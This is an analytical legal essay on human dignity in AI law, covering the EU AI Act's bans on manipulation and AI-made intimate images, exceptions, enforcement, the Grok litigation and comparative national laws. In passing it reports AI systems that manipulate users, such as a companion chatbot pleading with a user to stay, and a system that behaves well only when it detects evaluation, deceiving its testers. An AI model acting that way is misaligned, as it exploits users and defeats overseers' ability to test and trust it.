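Suppose a shopping app flashes images too briefly for users to notice, and 10 million users each buy a €2 chocolate bar they would not otherwise have bought. The company has bypassed their judgement to get their money, which is a fairly clear case of using people as tools. The Commission accepts that the number of victims matters, but it also requires the effect on each individual to be significant, and nobody has lost more than €2. The app therefore probably does not violate Article 5, even though it brought in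 €20 million. Consumer law might still forbid it, and separate EU rules ban subliminal techniques in television and video advertising.

The object formula has no such threshold. If the police record a couple's intimate conversation in their bedroom, they violate dignity even if the couple never suffer any consequences.

Requiring harm makes sense because advertisers, charities and political parties all try to influence people, and without that requirement regulators would have to judge every persuasive design. This reason is weaker for subliminal techniques, since no honest seller needs them.

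Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in a 2021 analysis of the Commission's draft that manipulation can cause harm gradually, without any single event reaching a threshold of seriousness. The final Act partly meets this objection, because its recitals include harm that may accumulate over time. The Commission also tells authorities to consider how long the harm lasts, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the victims are.

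Suppose a man spends three hours every evening with a companion chatbot. If it pleads with him whenever he tries to log off, and he stays 40 minutes longer than he intended, it is probably manipulating him. A few nights of too little sleep would not be significant harm, but months of insomnia and a lost job might be. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could drive some of them to suicide. The Commission would also ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. If the company's own data showed that its heaviest users were sleeping very little, it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

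The ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. The Commission points out that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because human testers give it better ratings when it uses them. This fits the object formula, under which good intentions do not excuse a violation. However, the Commission would not apply the ban if the manipulation is merely incidental and the provider took appropriate precautions. It takes a similar view of chatbots that occasionally make things up.

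People differ in how easily a technique influences them. The Commission takes its standard, the "average" individual, from consumer law, but allows authorities to consider a specific person where the manipulation is personalised. Considering the specific person suits human dignity, which belongs to each human being. It also suits current chatbots, which adapt to each user.

In one of its examples, the Commission thinks that the ban may cover a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated and behaves well only then, if significant harm is reasonably likely. Such a system deceives its testers, who may approve it when they would otherwise have rejected it. This reading is useful for AI safety, but it has little to do with using people as tools. It rests on the word "deceptive" in the article, so a judge would not need to rely on dignity to reach it.

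### Intimate images

The new ban on intimate images has no harm requirement. Point (ba) prohibits generating realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". In recital 11, the European Parliament and Council describe "nudification" apps as a severe risk to victims' dignity and autonomy. Point (ba) does not mention dignity, but it follows the idea of dignity more closely than the ban on manipulation does, because a victim need not show that she lost a job or became ill because of the picture.

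The ban in point (ba) depends on consent, which is consistent with dignity as empowerment, whereas point (bb) allows no consent to sexual material of children. The limits of point (ba) are mostly visual. It covers genitals, buttocks and female breasts, but not cartoons, physically impossible bodies or pictures in which the intimate parts stay hidden. It therefore does not cover a user who puts a colleague in a bikini, even to humiliate her. Nor does it cover changing the background of an existing nude. These limits leave some degrading pictures lawful under the Act, but engineers can build a filter based on visual criteria, which they could not do for a ban on "degrading images". Recital 16 preserves national remedies for violations of dignity, privacy and the right to one's image, so the colleague may still have a claim.

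The Act treats providers, who supply a system under their own name, differently from deployers, who use one under their authority. A provider violates the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. A provider also violates it if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification. A deployer violates it only by using the system to make such material.

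Suppose a company offers an image generator for holiday pictures and product design. Users discover a phrase that makes it undress people in uploaded photos. When the company tests the phrase on photos of consenting adults, it works in 400 of 1,000 attempts.

Although undressing people is not the generator's intended purpose, the company needs adequate safeguards because anyone can type the phrase and a success rate of 40% is surely reproducible. Recital 12 mentions cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. If the company adds a filter that catches 99% of the nudes, only 4 attempts in 1,000 will succeed, but 2 million attempts a month would still produce 8,000 such pictures.

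The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" this outcome, which suggests that 8,000 pictures are too many. Recital 12 is more lenient, treating safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Whether the company's filter is adequate would therefore depend largely on what other companies achieve. If the best filters catch 99.9%, only 800 pictures would get through, and the company would have trouble defending its own filter. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, so it must stop the phrase from working once it knows about it.

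An advertising agency that asks an image generator for a beach scene and unexpectedly gets a nude does not violate the ban, because generating a nude was not its purpose. If an employee enters a prompt to undress a model who has not consented, the agency may be liable for using the generator for a prohibited purpose, even if the provider has complied with the Act.

| Situation | Provider | Deployer |
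|---|---|---|
| App made to undress people without their consent | Violates the ban | Violates it by using the app for that purpose |
| General generator, the phrase works, no filter | Violates the ban | No violation if an agency makes only landscapes |
| State-of-the-art filter, which the deployer gets around | No violation, if it also corrects the misuse | Violates the ban |
| Unexpected nude from an ordinary request | No violation, unless the result is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate | No violation |

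Although dignity is inviolable, a provider can defend itself by pointing to reasonable safeguards. The person who deliberately makes the picture has no such defence. German law draws a similar line: the state may never violate dignity itself, but it has discretion in how it protects people from violations by others. A provider is in a comparable position when strangers misuse its product. A company that sells an undressing app is not in that position, and the Act does not give it the defence.

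The Act may not cover people who use a generator at home, because its duties for deployers exclude purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission does not count criminal activity as purely personal, so whether the Act applies may depend on national criminal law. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires states to punish people who make sexually explicit fakes and then publish them. A man who makes such pictures of a colleague and shows them to nobody may therefore escape both laws in some countries. The provider of the tool would still have to comply with the Act.

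### Exceptions to an inviolable value

If every practice in Article 5 violated dignity, and dignity were inviolable, none of the exceptions could be lawful. The medical exceptions are the easiest to reconcile with inviolable dignity. Emotion recognition that helps a doctor treat a patient serves the patient, so one can argue that it does not treat the patient as an object. On this view, the exception helps define what counts as a violation rather than excusing one.

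The article banning intimate images contains no medical exception. Recital 12 allows doctors to generate nude depictions of a patient who cannot consent, for example in an emergency, but point (ba) requires explicit consent. In *Nilsson* (1998), the European Court of Justice held that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from the provisions of an EU law. On a literal reading, a surgeon who simulates the reconstruction of an unconscious woman's breast is therefore using a prohibited system. A court would probably protect the surgeon, perhaps by reading the article in light of the patient's rights to life and health, but it would have been better to put the exception in the article.

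The safety exception to the emotion ban is harder to justify in terms of dignity, because it may protect people other than the person being monitored. A company running a chemical plant might want software to warn it that an operator is panicking. The operator may object that their feelings are private, and the company will answer that an explosion would harm others. An employer could also stretch the exception by describing all anger as a safety risk. Even where the exception applies, the system usually counts as high-risk and remains subject to data protection and employment law.

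Live facial recognition raises the problem most clearly. The police may use it to find missing persons, victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and people suspected of certain serious crimes, and to prevent terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life. If they scan 50,000 visitors at a festival to find a kidnapped girl, and the software wrongly matches one visitor in 1,000, it will flag about 50 innocent people. The police scan all the visitors for somebody else's benefit, though none of them caused the danger or agreed to the scan.

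If the scan violated the visitors' dignity, saving the girl's life could not justify it, just as saving the lives in the stadium could not justify shooting down the airliner. Since the EU allows the scan, its legislators must have regarded it as a serious interference with privacy and not as a violation of dignity in itself. Article 5 supports this reading by requiring a proportionality test, with quantities that resemble those in Alexy's formula. The use must be strictly necessary, and the police have to compare the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm they want to prevent with the consequences for the people they scan. A judge or independent authority must normally approve the search beforehand. No one may take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match, so an officer has to check before arresting any of the 50.

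Some opponents of facial recognition would say the legislators were wrong, because a state that can identify everyone in a square treats them all as suspects. The German judgment on police data analysis partly supports them. The court objected to analysis that draws in bystanders, but it also applied a proportionality test.

### Armies, intelligence agencies and laboratories

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of organisation involved. A private contractor that runs live facial recognition for an intelligence agency is therefore outside the Act, while police officers who use the same software to look for a pickpocket violate Article 5. A company that sells one system for both national security and law enforcement has to comply with the Act.

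This exclusion does not mean that soldiers or terror suspects have less dignity. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and national constitutions and human rights treaties continue to apply. Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, for example, binds German intelligence agencies regardless of what the AI Act covers.

Governments may still be tempted to use the national security exclusion. Preventing terrorism counts as both police work and national security, so if a government moves a search for suspected bombers from the police to an intelligence agency, the safeguards in Article 5 no longer apply. The Commission cites case law under which a state cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. Judges therefore have some control, but only if someone learns of the search and can bring a case.

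The Act gives researchers more freedom than French bioethics law does. It excludes systems that scientists develop and use solely for research, and it lets companies experiment with manipulative techniques before they release a product. A psychologist can therefore study how subliminal messages from a chatbot affect volunteers without violating the ban on manipulation. The exclusion for product development ends when a company or authority tests a system in real-world conditions. For example, the Commission says that a municipality that recruits volunteers to test facial recognition during carnival must comply with the Act or use one of its special testing regimes.

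### Narrow reading, fines and enforcement

The Commission thinks that authorities should interpret the bans in Article 5 narrowly, because these bans interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. A company should be able to tell what is forbidden before it risks a fine of millions. But in *Brüstle*, the European Court of Justice read "human embryo" broadly because the patent directive aimed to protect dignity. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court, and a claimant could cite *Brüstle* for a broad reading of "manipulative". However, the inventor in *Brüstle* lost part of a patent, whereas a violation of Article 5 can lead to a very large fine. That difference supports the Commission's narrow reading in proceedings over fines, though less clearly if the only question is whether a system may stay on the market.

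The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that for small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies. If a start-up earns €2 million a year from an undressing app, its maximum fine is €140,000. Having to take the app off the market may matter more to such a firm than the fine. Each member state decides whether authorities can fine public bodies, so a city that scores benefit applicants might face no fine.

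The original bans have applied since February 2025, and the rules on fines since August 2025. Enforcement has been slow. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged in 2026 that member states were late in setting up the necessary authorities. In October 2026, more than a year and a half after the bans began to apply, Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5.

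According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026), the Commission asked Meta, Google Search and the app stores of Apple and Google on the ban's first day what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading. It used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, because most people find these apps through app stores and search engines. It also published draft guidelines on the new bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

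Victims can complain to a national authority or to the Commission's AI Office, or go directly to court. Which office is responsible depends partly on who trained the general-purpose model underlying the image generator. The AI Office usually supervises the generator if the company that offers it also trained the model, while a national authority usually does if the company licensed the model from an unrelated one. Victims can hardly be expected to know this, so the authorities will need to forward complaints that reach the wrong office.

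### Critics and replies

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, campaigned for broader bans while the EU was negotiating the Act, and together with other groups it criticised the result as full of loopholes. One complaint concerns the exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition. To use it after a kidnapping, police need cameras and software already in place, so the exceptions require a permanent system that could scan everyone at any time. The ban also doesn't cover searches of recorded footage, which face other requirements, although the person in the recording loses the same anonymity.

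Supporters of the exceptions reply that a complete ban would deny the police a tool that might save a kidnapped girl. They can add that the Act itself does not authorise any search. A member state must first pass a law allowing such searches, and it may set stricter rules or decline to pass one. This is a fair answer on the law, but it does not address the worry about permanent cameras.

Critics also object to the narrow scope of other bans. The Act prohibits using a person's profile to predict that they will commit a crime, but the ban generally does not cover predicting crime in their street, even if the police then stop the same residents every week. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not borders, where an officer may use software intended to detect lies. An asylum seeker has even less power to refuse than an employee, so if the imbalance of power justifies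 the ban at work, it is hard to see why it does not justify one at the border.

EDRi and others make a similar point about exports. The Act regulates systems that companies supply or use in the EU, so a European company may be able to build a banned system and sell it elsewhere. This gap exists because the Act is an internal market law, but people outside the EU have the same dignity as people inside it.

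Defenders of the Act answer that Article 5 was not meant to cover every abuse. Systems it does not ban often count as high-risk and must then meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and data protection law applies in any case. The 2026 amendment has weakened this answer for now. It postponed the main high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, policing and border control, so the applicant with a score of 86 cannot yet rely on them.

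Defenders also answer that legislators can extend the list. The Act requires the Commission to review the list every year, and the EU added two bans about two years after adopting the Act, much faster than France has revised its bioethics law. Both new bans cover practices that hardly anyone defends in public. Extending the bans to border control or recorded footage would be harder, because the governments that would have to agree use these tools themselves.

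## Who is bound, and what happens without a dignity clause

Article 5 of the AI Act binds companies because EU legislators wrote it to apply to them, but the dignity clauses behind it mostly bind states. Article 1(1) of the Basic Law places its duty on "all state authority", and Article 51 of the Charter addresses the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Companies build and run most AI systems, so anyone who wants to use dignity against one of them has to show how the state's duty leads to a duty for the company.

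### Four routes to a company

Suppose a private German landlord with 30,000 flats buys the software that the city uses to score benefit applicants, adapts it to predict unpaid rent and automatically rejects everyone who scores above 80. An applicant rejected by the city could cite Article 1(1) directly, but one rejected by the landlord would do best to rely on legislation. Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act's ban on social scoring apply to private companies too, and she would have to prove only what those provisions require.

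If no statute helped her, she could sue the state for failing in its duty to protect her from the landlord, but the state has wide discretion. Under the Constitutional Court's 2021 climate ruling, she would win only if the state had done nothing, or if its measures were manifestly unsuitable or fell far short of their goal.

Even winning a case can achieve little. During the pandemic, people with disabilities feared that doctors would pass them over if intensive-care beds ran out. In December 2021 the Court held that parliament had failed to protect them, relying on the ban on disability discrimination rather than on dignity alone. Parliament passed a law a year later, but the Court struck it down in 2025 because the federal parliament had lacked the power to pass it. The complainants therefore had no federal statute to protect them almost four years after they won.

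The third route is private law. Civil judges are part of the state, so fundamental rights bind them when they interpret open terms such as "good faith" or "good morals". The Constitutional Court established this in its *Lüth* judgment of 1958, and lawyers call it indirect horizontal effect. In 1954, the Federal Court of Justice had already derived a general right of personality from Articles 1 and 2 of the Basic Law and held that everyone must respect it. If an image generator alters a woman's photo to show her naked, she can use that right to demand an injunction and damages from the company. The rejected tenant has a weaker claim, since nobody has exposed her or lied about her.

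Dignity can decide a private dispute in this way, but judges seldom find a violation. The fashion company Benetton ran an advertisement showing a bare buttock stamped "H.I.V. POSITIVE". The Federal Court of Justice banned it under competition law because it offended the dignity of people with HIV. In 2003 the Constitutional Court agreed that free speech must always give way to dignity, but reversed the ban because the picture could draw attention to suffering without mocking anyone.

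The last route is direct horizontal effect, in which the clause itself binds the company. Some German scholars defend it for Article 1(1), because the sentence declaring dignity inviolable does not specify against whom. The Constitutional Court has generally kept to indirect effect, but this can still place demanding duties on private parties. In a 2018 case about a football fan banned from stadiums, the Court held under the equality clause that an organiser who opens events to a large public needs a factual reason to exclude someone and must normally hear the person first. If judges extended that reasoning to very large landlords, the tenant would get a hearing and reasons without having to show that anyone had treated her as an object.

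### The EU Court and the Charter

The European Court of Justice has held that people can rely on several Charter rights directly against private parties (direct horizontal effect). In *Egenberger* (C-414/16), a Protestant welfare organisation had rejected a job applicant who belonged to no church. The Court held in April 2018 that she could rely on the ban on discrimination (Article 21) and the right to an effective remedy (Article 47) against a private employer, and that national judges must set aside conflicting law. That November, it held that the right to paid annual leave (Article 31(2)) also has direct horizontal effect, in a case where a widow claimed payment from her late husband's employer for his untaken leave. But in 2014 it had refused to give that effect to workers' right to information and consultation (Article 27), because that article depends on conditions laid down in other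 laws.

The test is therefore whether an article is complete without further legislation. Article 1 attaches no conditions to dignity, so on its wording it should pass. However, the Court does not appear to have applied it against a private party, and there is a reasonable argument for caution. An employer knows roughly what to do if every worker has a right to paid leave, but a landlord who reads that dignity is inviolable does not know whether to switch off the software. In both 2018 cases, a directive also supplied the detail.

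Direct effect would raise another difficulty in Germany. If protection is absolute, the landlord could not justify a violation by citing its property rights or losses from unpaid rent. Judges would probably respond by finding fewer violations, as they did in the Benetton case.

### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe (2024) faced the same question about companies when it drafted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. Article 7 requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" in relation to AI systems. In the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, the Council says that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points" or seem so human that it interferes with dignity. A regulator could apply the second example to companion chatbots.

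A party can comply with Article 7 through laws it already has, because the article allows it to "maintain" measures. The drafters also did not intend the treaty to create new human rights. A draft reproduced in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) included dignity in the treaty's statement of purpose, but the final Article 1 mentions only human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

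The Council of Europe listed forbidden acts in its 1997 Oviedo Convention on biomedicine, but its AI treaty has no such list. Under Article 16(4), each party must assess the need for a ban, a moratorium or another measure where it considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The duty is circular, since it arises only once a government has judged the use incompatible. According to the explanatory report, each party makes that judgment for itself. Parties should reserve bans for unacceptable risks and provide for reviewing them. A government that considers emotion tracking at work incompatible with human rights, but concludes that warning notices are enough, has probably complied.

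The treaty's principles apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that scores benefit applicants for a city. For other companies, a party may either apply the principles or take "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU has declared that it will apply the principles through the AI Act. A landlord's scoring software could therefore be subject to binding rules in one country and a code of conduct in another, even though both comply with the treaty. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

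According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, twenty states and the EU had signed the treaty by October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification doesn't count toward those three. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification, so a fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

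### Italy, South Korea and Brazil

Some national legislatures have written dignity into their own AI statutes. Article 11 of Italy's Law 132/2025 provides that the use of AI at work must be safe, reliable and transparent and may not conflict with human dignity. The provision is operative, so a warehouse worker whose employer's software times her toilet breaks could cite it in court. But the law sets no specific penalty for breaching it, and judges would have to decide what it forbids. Another article is much easier to enforce and doesn't require a prosecutor to mention dignity. It makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to spread AI-made or altered images, videos or voices of a person without consent if they can deceive and cause unjust harm.

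South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, mentions protecting people's dignity in its statement of purpose, but its enforceable duties mostly concern information and risk. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, label realistic synthetic content, and provide human oversight for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act has no list of banned practices like the one in Article 5 of the EU's law.

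Brazil's constitution names the dignity of the human person among the foundations of the republic. Its AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, begins with the "centrality of the human person" and bans specific systems, including social scoring by public authorities and autonomous weapons. Fines could reach 50 million reais per violation. If the bill became law in that form, companies would check their systems against the list of bans, as they do in the EU.

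### Intimate images in three legal systems

Legislators without a dignity clause to rely on have also restricted AI-made nudes. The US Constitution does not mention dignity, although Montana's does. Congress passed the Take It Down Act under its power to regulate interstate commerce. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish AI-made nudes of adults online without their consent, if the publisher intended or caused harm. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces that duty.

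The United Kingdom has no codified constitution. It has incorporated the European Convention on Human Rights into its law, but the Convention's main text does not contain the word "dignity". In England and Wales, Parliament dealt with the images through the law on sexual offences. Sharing them without consent has been a crime since January 2024. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime to make one, or to ask someone else to make one, even if nobody else sees it.

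The European Convention can require such laws even without a dignity clause. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone posted a sexual advertisement in the name of a twelve-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to identify the person. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life.

India has the strongest dignity law of the three. Its constitution's preamble speaks of the dignity of the individual, and its Supreme Court treats dignity as part of the right to life and personal liberty in Article 21. In *Kaushal Kishor* (2023), a majority of the court held that people can enforce Article 21 against private parties as well as the state. Yet the government regulates these images through its information technology rules. A platform that receives a complaint about a nude or sexual image of a person, including a digitally altered one,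 must remove the image within two hours (24 hours until February 2026) or risk losing its immunity for what users post.

| | United States (federal) | England and Wales | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law targets | Publishing, and failing to remove | Making, requesting and sharing | Publishing, and failing to remove |
| Is proof of harm needed? | Harm or intent to harm, for images of adults | No | No |
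| Does consent make the image lawful? | Yes | Yes | Not if it is sexually explicit and someone publishes it online |
| Legal ground | Power over interstate commerce | Sexual offences | Obscenity and conditions for platforms' immunity |

India's obscenity law punishes publishing sexually explicit material online even if the people in it consented. A model may therefore lawfully license her likeness for explicit AI images in London but not in Delhi. This resembles dignity as constraint, although obscenity law is older and protects public morals.

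### The Dutch order against Grok

On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of X, his social network, could use Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to edit pictures posted there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The companies then restricted image generation to paying users and added filters.

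Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. The companies' lawyers categorically denied that Grok still allowed such images, but also argued that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. Offlimits presented a video that showed a real man undressing, which it had made with Grok on 9 March from a photograph of him.

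The Amsterdam District Court issued its *Interim Judgement* (2026) on 26 March, seven weeks after the foundation's first letter. The judgement prohibits xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok while Grok violates the order on undressing. Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The order makes no express allowance for a state-of-the-art filter, unlike the EU's new ban on systems that make such images.

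The judge did not mention dignity. Undressing a real person in a picture involves processing that person's data, so the GDPR was enough. The GDPR did not cover images of children who do not exist, because they have no data to protect. For these, the judge relied on Dutch tort law, which requires people to follow unwritten standards of proper social conduct. The companies also argued that users make the images and Grok is merely their tool. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to stop it, whether or not xAI is also liable for the images.

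### What a dignity clause would have added

England has no dignity clause, but its law shows that legislators can ban these images, and even protect what dignity is supposed to protect, without one. A man who uses AI on his own computer to make a nude image of a colleague, and shows it to nobody, has caused no harm that she can prove, but he has used her as material for his own purposes. He commits a crime in England, while the EU's AI Act may not cover him. By contrast, South Korea's AI law lists protecting dignity as a purpose but bans no AI practice.

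The comparison is limited because legislators may have had dignity in mind without naming it, and because hardly anyone defends digitally undressing strangers. A dignity clause might make more difference on emotion tracking or social scoring, where companies and governments have something to lose. The Dutch case also suggests that courts need some open-ended rule for victims whom the statutes don't cover. The Amsterdam court applied a standard of proper social conduct, which is no more precise than dignity.

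A dignity clause probably matters most when someone defends humiliating fake images as free speech. In 1987 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the conviction of a cartoonist who had drawn the politician Franz Josef Strauß as a copulating pig. It held that the drawings violated Strauß's dignity, so artistic freedom could not justify them. A year later, in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, the US Supreme Court protected a parody in which a well-known preacher describes having drunken sex with his mother, because no reader would take it for fact. That reasoning would not protect a photorealistic fake that people believe, but it might protect a clearly labeled one, which would humiliate the victim almost as much. The German approach protects such victims better, but it also allows courts to punish political satire.

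American judges now have to apply free speech law to image generators. A Minnesota law in force since August 2026 bars companies from letting users create realistic nudes of identifiable people, with civil penalties of up to $500,000. The state senate passed it unanimously, and all but one member of the lower house supported it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). xAI sued, arguing that the law is an overbroad restriction on speech and on the tools people use for it. Minnesota replied that the law is narrowly tailored, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026).

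In September District Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. He cited the "undisputed harm" of the technology and the state's interest in curbing it, according to *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026). On 2 October a federal appeals court suspended the law while it considers xAI's appeal. The court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order, so it is not yet clear whether the judges object to banning the images or only to holding companies responsible for what their users make.

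## Whether dignity gives a determinate standard

A court that has a dignity clause still has to decide what it forbids. German judges found a violation in a laser game that was lawful in Britain, and in the dwarf-throwing case both Wackenheim and the French state claimed dignity for their side. Sceptics conclude that dignity cannot tell a company which AI systems it may deploy. Their case combines points that several critics have made separately:

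1. A law that restricts AI must let people tell in advance which uses it forbids.
2. People who appeal to dignity hold rival conceptions of it, and these sort AI systems differently.
3. Lawyers have no accepted method for choosing between the conceptions.
4. Dignity therefore cannot restrict the use of AI by itself.

### How much a law has to settle in advance

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that laws should be open, clear and prospective, so that people can plan their lives around them. McCrudden notes that some critics may think judges violate this ideal when they rely on dignity. A company that risks a fine of 7% of its turnover has an especially strong claim to know the rules before it releases a product.

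No law settles every case, so it is fairer to count a standard as determinate if competent lawyers can predict what it permits and forbids in most cases. Uncertainty is also easier to accept when the worst outcome is an order to change the software than when someone may go to prison.

Even a criminal statute can use the word "dignity" and set a determinate standard. German law punishes people who distribute films that show cruel violence against human beings in a way that violates human dignity. In 1992 the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the confiscation of the American horror film *The Evil Dead*. It held that the offence was precise enough if judges confined it to films meant to make viewers deny the respect due to every human being. But it overturned the confiscation, partly because the lower courts had counted the film's zombies as human beings. Parliament later extended the offence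 to "human-like beings". Judges could apply the word "dignity" because the statute tied it to a particular act, which a clause that merely declares dignity inviolable does not do.

### A shared core

McCrudden finds that everyone who uses the term "dignity" accepts three claims: every human being has intrinsic worth, others must respect that worth, and the state exists for the individual. The Universal Declaration's drafters deliberately went no further. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher who advised UNESCO, thought governments could agree to prohibit torture as long as they did not have to agree on why it was wrong.

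Judges agree much less when they apply these claims. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 1975 that a foetus has dignity, while Hungary's, under a very similar clause, let parliament decide whether a foetus is a person. An Israeli judge condemned alligator-wrestling shows for humiliating the alligators. McCrudden concludes that courts share the concept of dignity but no particular conception of it, and that no country has a coherent conception across all rights.

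Carozza (2008), in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights: A Reply*, answers that the core is worth more than this suggests, because it rules out torture, disappearances and inhuman prisons, the violations that matter most to people in much of the world. People sometimes call a standard vague because they dislike what it clearly forbids. Carozza quotes President George W. Bush, who complained in 2006 that the Geneva Conventions' ban on outrages upon dignity was "wide open to interpretation". By then American interrogators had waterboarded prisoners, which the ban clearly covers.

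Carozza also objects to McCrudden's choice of cases. Abortion, euthanasia and hate speech divide judges under any standard, but courts that discuss dignity in death penalty cases seem to agree more. McCrudden had already admitted that his examples might show disagreement only at the margins.

Carozza's other reply helps companies less. He argues that countries can legitimately turn the same principle into different rules, a process that natural lawyers call *determinatio*. For example, a country can meet its duty to keep roads safe by having everyone drive on the left or everyone drive on the right. But a driver needs to know which side to use, and the duty alone does not settle that. Carozza also points out that a lack of consensus does not make a claim about dignity false. In the sixteenth century Bartolomé de las Casas was right that the peoples of the Americas had equal worth, even though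 others denied it. But a company's lawyers have to predict what judges will decide, which is much harder when judges disagree.

### Seven systems and four conceptions

The number of AI systems that fall within the core determines how far the sceptics' second premise holds for AI. *Human dignity and AI* (Teo, 2023) distinguishes four interpretations of dignity: a ban on using people as instruments, protection of vulnerable groups, respect for self-worth and autonomy, and protection of humanity. The test below keeps three of these but replaces the protection of vulnerable groups with the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea of equal rank, which overlaps with it considerably and is easier to apply.

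"Dignity" once meant high rank. Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, argues that the modern idea gives everyone a rank that used to belong to a few. In 1606, for instance, an English court held that officers could not arrest a countess for debt, and today ordinary debtors have much the same protection. On this view, everyone's high rank entitles them to a hearing, to reasons, and to freedom from humiliation by officials.

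The four conceptions can then be turned into tests:

- **No instrumental use:** nobody may treat a person as a mere object for other people's purposes.
- **Autonomy:** nobody may override or bypass a person's informed choices.
- **Equal rank:** nobody may give a person a lower standing than others, for example by denying them a hearing.
- **Dignity of humankind:** nobody may degrade or replace something essential to human life, even if everyone involved agrees.

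No court has applied all four to these systems. The verdicts in the table are the author's own, and a careful lawyer could dispute several of them.

| System | No instrumental use | Autonomy | Equal rank | Dignity of humankind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification tool: undresses a colleague in a photo without her consent | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| General social score: one number for a citizen's whole conduct decides access to loans, trains and schools | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Unclear |
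| Emotion recognition at work: staff get €100 a month and may freely refuse, but managers are exempt | Permits | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| Fully automated benefits refusal: final, without reasons or review | Forbids | Unclear | Forbids | Forbids |
| Care robot: washes an 82-year-old man who prefers it and can ask for a human carer | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Companion chatbot: talks to a lonely adult and never presses him to stay | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
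| AI judge: hears shoplifters, sentences them more consistently than human judges do, and allows an appeal to a human | Permits | Unclear | Unclear | Forbids |

At least three conceptions of dignity forbid each of the nudification tool, the social score and the final benefits refusal, and none permits any of them. The "unclear" verdicts have different causes. Someone who values a community's shared standards might welcome a score that rewards good conduct. The benefits refusal ignores what the applicant would have said, but it does not override a choice she has made. Nobody chooses to receive a criminal sentence, whether from a human or a machine. Consistent sentences treat offenders equally, but one can also argue that only an equal may judge a person.

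The conceptions conflict over the other four systems, and every conflict involves the dignity of humankind, which forbids six of the seven systems and permits none. Without that conception, the others would conflict only over emotion recognition, where workers can agree to the monitoring but have a lower standing than the managers who are not monitored. The main disagreement is therefore over whether dignity belongs only to individuals or also to the species.

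That split also explains why, as Rueda and colleagues point out, people have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots. Both sides can use the word correctly. A defender can appeal to an old man's wish not to have a stranger wash him, while an opponent can argue that human beings owe it to one another to care for the old.

The legal sources do not rule out the dignity of humankind. In *The Evil Dead* case, the German court said that dignity also belongs to the human being as a species. But there is a good reason to leave it out, because human dignity in law is the equal worth of every human being, and a species does not have equal worth with anyone.

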